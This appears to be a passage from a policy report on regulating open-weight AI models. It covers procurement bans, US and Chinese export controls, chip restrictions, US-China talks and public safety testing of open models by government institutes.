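In the report's own example, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October. According to public reports cited by the chairmen, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China running on a DeepSeek model. No American purchasing rule would have bound the attacker. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts the general objection well, asking whether restricting access to one provider controls a capability or only decides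 who can use it easily. The rule may even hurt defenders who obey it. When Hugging Face was attacked in July, it turned to a Chinese open model after American services refused to help. A company doing federal contract work could be barred from doing the same.

A broad ban would also disrupt a large amount of lawful use. According to a commentary in Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models accounted for roughly 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter in 2026, up from under 2% of all its traffic in late 2024. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a ban on open weights could be carried out at all.

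A government could require sellers to supply recent test results for the model inside any product it buys, whether American or Chinese, instead of excluding models by country. The rule would bind the seller, usually a local software or cloud company, even if the developer was abroad. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new reporting duties on developers, but it expressly lets them set rules for what their own governments buy and use. California could therefore still ask for test results on a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, which neither SB 53 nor the federal bill covers.

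The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a milder approach, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. These warnings would be more believable if officials tested both American and Chinese models.

### The June directive and the limits of export controls

Export controls restrict what people may send or release to foreigners, and the United States has used them for decades on weapons and sensitive technology. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if applied at the right "chokepoints", because developers lose control once they publish the weights. Events in June showed that controls applied at the wrong point can work very badly, even for a closed model.

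On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a limited set of vetted users, and lifted the controls four days later, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Anthropic had meanwhile changed its privacy policy so that it could collect users' citizenship.

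The legal basis was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used a type of letter meant to notify a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence. Commerce cited a rule on military intelligence in a set of countries that includes Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality, and Commerce did not explain in it what military-intelligence use the models had.

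The larger problem was whether anything had been exported. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export even inside the United States. But a person who uses a hosted model receives only its answers, not its weights. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not itself a release. The government could reply that users can distil a model by asking it enough questions. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds this unconvincing, because the rules on releases to foreigners already exclude finished software that people can, with effort, reverse-engineer. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the directive on June 23. Mayer Brown (2026) warned that if Commerce can regulate remote access this way, the precedent could reach well beyond one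 or two developers, to companies selling AI through the cloud.

Export rules exempt software that is already widely available, including published weights, partly to protect free access to information. A Biden administration rule issued in January 2025 would have required a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations anywhere in the world, but Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* notes that it did not control open-weight models. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, the practical reason for leaving open models out is that nobody can contain them after publication.

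In June, the government restricted a model whose weights had never left American servers, while anyone abroad could still download open models under rules that treat published files as beyond control. This has the peculiar result that a foreign user could lose access to a monitored model but keep access to unmonitored ones.

If Khawam is right about chokepoints, the obvious one for an American open model is the moment before publication. Access to the weights is probably a release of technology, as the *Harvard Law Review* essay accepts, so a licence requirement would have a firmer basis there than for a chat service. But it would raise First Amendment problems. Mark and Scher (2025) think the amendment probably doesn't protect weights as such, but that restricting an open release would still be a "prior restraint", a requirement to get government permission before publishing, which American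 courts rarely allow. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and would build free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. A duty to send test results to a government before publishing is probably easier to defend, since the developer can release the model whatever the results.

Export controls also do little for disclosure. A company applying for a licence has to tell officials about its model, but the public may not learn of it. The June letter was secret until Bloomberg published it four days later, and it gave hospitals and software makers no usable warning. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the directive as the compulsory review that the president's June order had disclaimed, with even less process.

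The FRONTIER Act would improve on this. The executive branch could restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders, so a letter like June's, issued on those grounds, would be unenforceable. A first order would lapse after at most 45 days, and the developer could ask for a hearing. The Secretary of Commerce would have to tell Congress about any order within three days and publish final orders, with redactions. But the orders would not help against the Chinese developer or the retrainer in the five cases, because neither would have trained a model above 10²⁶ operations.

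### Chips as a point of control

A developer in China can ignore an American reporting rule, but it may still need American chips to train its next model. Chip controls are therefore one of the few ways Washington can affect a foreign open model before it exists. Chinese laboratories had been renting chips overseas that they couldn't import. Since November 19, Commerce has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The Business Times reported, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it can no longer rent chips overseas at all.

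A delay of that size would matter to defenders who currently have four to seven months, but the record of earlier controls is less encouraging. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that they can slow China down but can't secure a lasting American lead. According to the Lawfare commentary, the gap narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions. That doesn't prove the controls failed, since the gap might have closed faster without them. But Z.AI has been on Commerce's Entity List, which restricts what American firms can supply to it, since January 2025, and it still produced GLM-5.3.

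Chip rules also provide no information about what a model can do. Commerce could change that by granting licences on condition that the customer let an outside laboratory test any large model before publishing its weights. A Chinese company might accept that condition for a data centre in Malaysia, or it might use Chinese chips instead. Washington would also have to give up some of the delay that the chip rules cause, and current policy shows no sign that it would do so in exchange for test results.

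### What China requires of its own developers

Only China's government has clear power over most of the leading open-weight developers. Webster has no doubt that it could stop a company from publishing weights, by legal means or otherwise, and infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek's V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

Existing Chinese rules mainly cover services, with particular emphasis on political censorship and monitoring. The country's 2023 interim measures require companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. A company that only posts weights on a foreign website is not clearly providing such a service, so the rules may not cover the kind of release that worries other countries.

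Webster gives several reasons Beijing has allowed open releases so far. The releases bring Chinese companies attention, investment and foreign cloud customers, and they suit start-ups that lack the chips to serve many users themselves. Officials are probably not afraid of dissidents with open models, because they already watch the platforms anyone would need to reach a large audience. They might come to fear cyberattacks on China or a demonstration that a model can help create a pathogen. Even then, they could order developers to filter training data or strengthen refusals instead of banning open releases.

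One reason Beijing may allow open releases is that China is slightly behind. If the strongest models produce some unexpected danger, American companies will probably meet it first, and Beijing may believe it will have time to block or change its own companies' releases. This works only if Chinese officials hear about the danger. An American developer that reports a serious biological capability only to a classified review gives them no reason to stop an equivalent open model six months later. This is an argument for publishing at least the level of risk, even when the details stay secret.

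President Xi Jinping's speech in July is consistent with either course, because he called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. That month, Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, saw signs that both governments meant to limit open models, with Beijing apparently considering export restrictions.

A draft followed on October 16. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that it covers 23 technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft has a gap similar to the one in the American rules.

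| What crosses the border | American export rules | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from a model on the developer's own servers | Commerce required a licence for two models in June, on a disputed legal basis | Not covered |
| Weights that are not yet public | The 2025 rule for closed models above 10²⁶ operations is no longer in effect | Deploying a restricted model overseas needs a licence |
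| Technology that is already public | Exempt | Exempt |

The draft exempts technology that open-source releases or papers have already made public, so it wouldn't cover existing copies of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing. If that includes the first publication of a model's weights, a Chinese ministry would learn about each listed release beforehand and could ask for test results. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* says companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. Either licensing or registration could give China's government the kind of early warning that other governments lack. The accounts of the draft don't mention sharing that information abroad.

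### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Xi came to Washington on September 24 for a summit with President Trump. AI safety was on many people's minds, but Hedlin wrote as the meeting opened that what to do about open-weight models had received surprisingly little attention. The two governments have talked more about distillation. American agencies accuse Chinese developers of using it to copy American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July.

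That dispute is about who owns a capability, and the two sides may never settle it. A narrower agreement to share warnings looks more achievable for biology than for hacking. An outbreak that began with a Chinese or American open model would threaten both countries, so each would gain from hearing that a model had crossed a biological red line. Each government may want hacking capabilities for its own agencies, which would give it a reason to withhold what it knew. Even a biological agreement would be hard to verify for closed models, though either side could download an open model's weights and check.

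### Public testing of open models

That last point suggests a way round most of the gaps in the five cases. Anyone can get the weights of an open model, so a public institute can test it without relying on the developer's consent, money or honesty, even if the developer is in Hangzhou or has $40 million in revenue. The British and American institutes already do some of this testing, and the House chairmen want the United States to do it systematically for Chinese models.

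Public tests have some advantages over a developer's own report. The institute can test every model the same way, which makes the results easier to compare. It can remove a model's refusals before testing, and it can retrain a copy to see how dangerous others could make it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The institute also has no product to sell, but it may answer to politicians, and the pause on CAISI's public reports this summer is a reason to want several institutes in different countries.

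Cost limits how many models a government testing institute can cover. If a thorough set of biological and cyber tests cost a hypothetical $1 million per model, testing 25 models a year would cost $25 million, which a government can easily afford. Testing all of the more than 160,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models would cost more than $160 billion. An institute would have to pick the strongest originals and a few widely downloaded altered copies, and it would miss a little-known copy with hazardous training. Hosts could help it choose by reporting which copies are spreading fastest.

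An institute could not learn from the weights, however many models it tested, what developers left out of the training data, what their staff found and chose not to report, whether they are running stronger models internally, or who is misusing the models. To get that information, a government still needs to impose duties on developers, and on the hosts and victims who see attacks.

The main weakness is that a test may come after the weights are public, as CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 did, when copies already downloaded can't be recalled. A bad result can still serve as a warning to hospitals, help software makers decide what to repair first, and give the European Commission grounds to designate the model. It can also influence how carefully the developer handles its next release.

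The Kimi K3 release went better because Moonshot offered the model as a hosted service first, and the institutes published their findings four days before the weights came out. A hosted period before every major open-weight release would make early findings routine, and a period of several weeks would leave time for biological tests, which take longer. A law could require a hosted period from the developers it covers. For other developers, the institutes would depend on goodwill, or on cloud contracts and public buyers that require early testing.

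Even with four days left, the British and American governments had no obvious way to stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3. The Chinese government did, and it could read the results at the same time as everyone else. An institute that found something much worse than the problems in Kimi K3 would do better to call Moonshot and the Chinese government before publishing anything.
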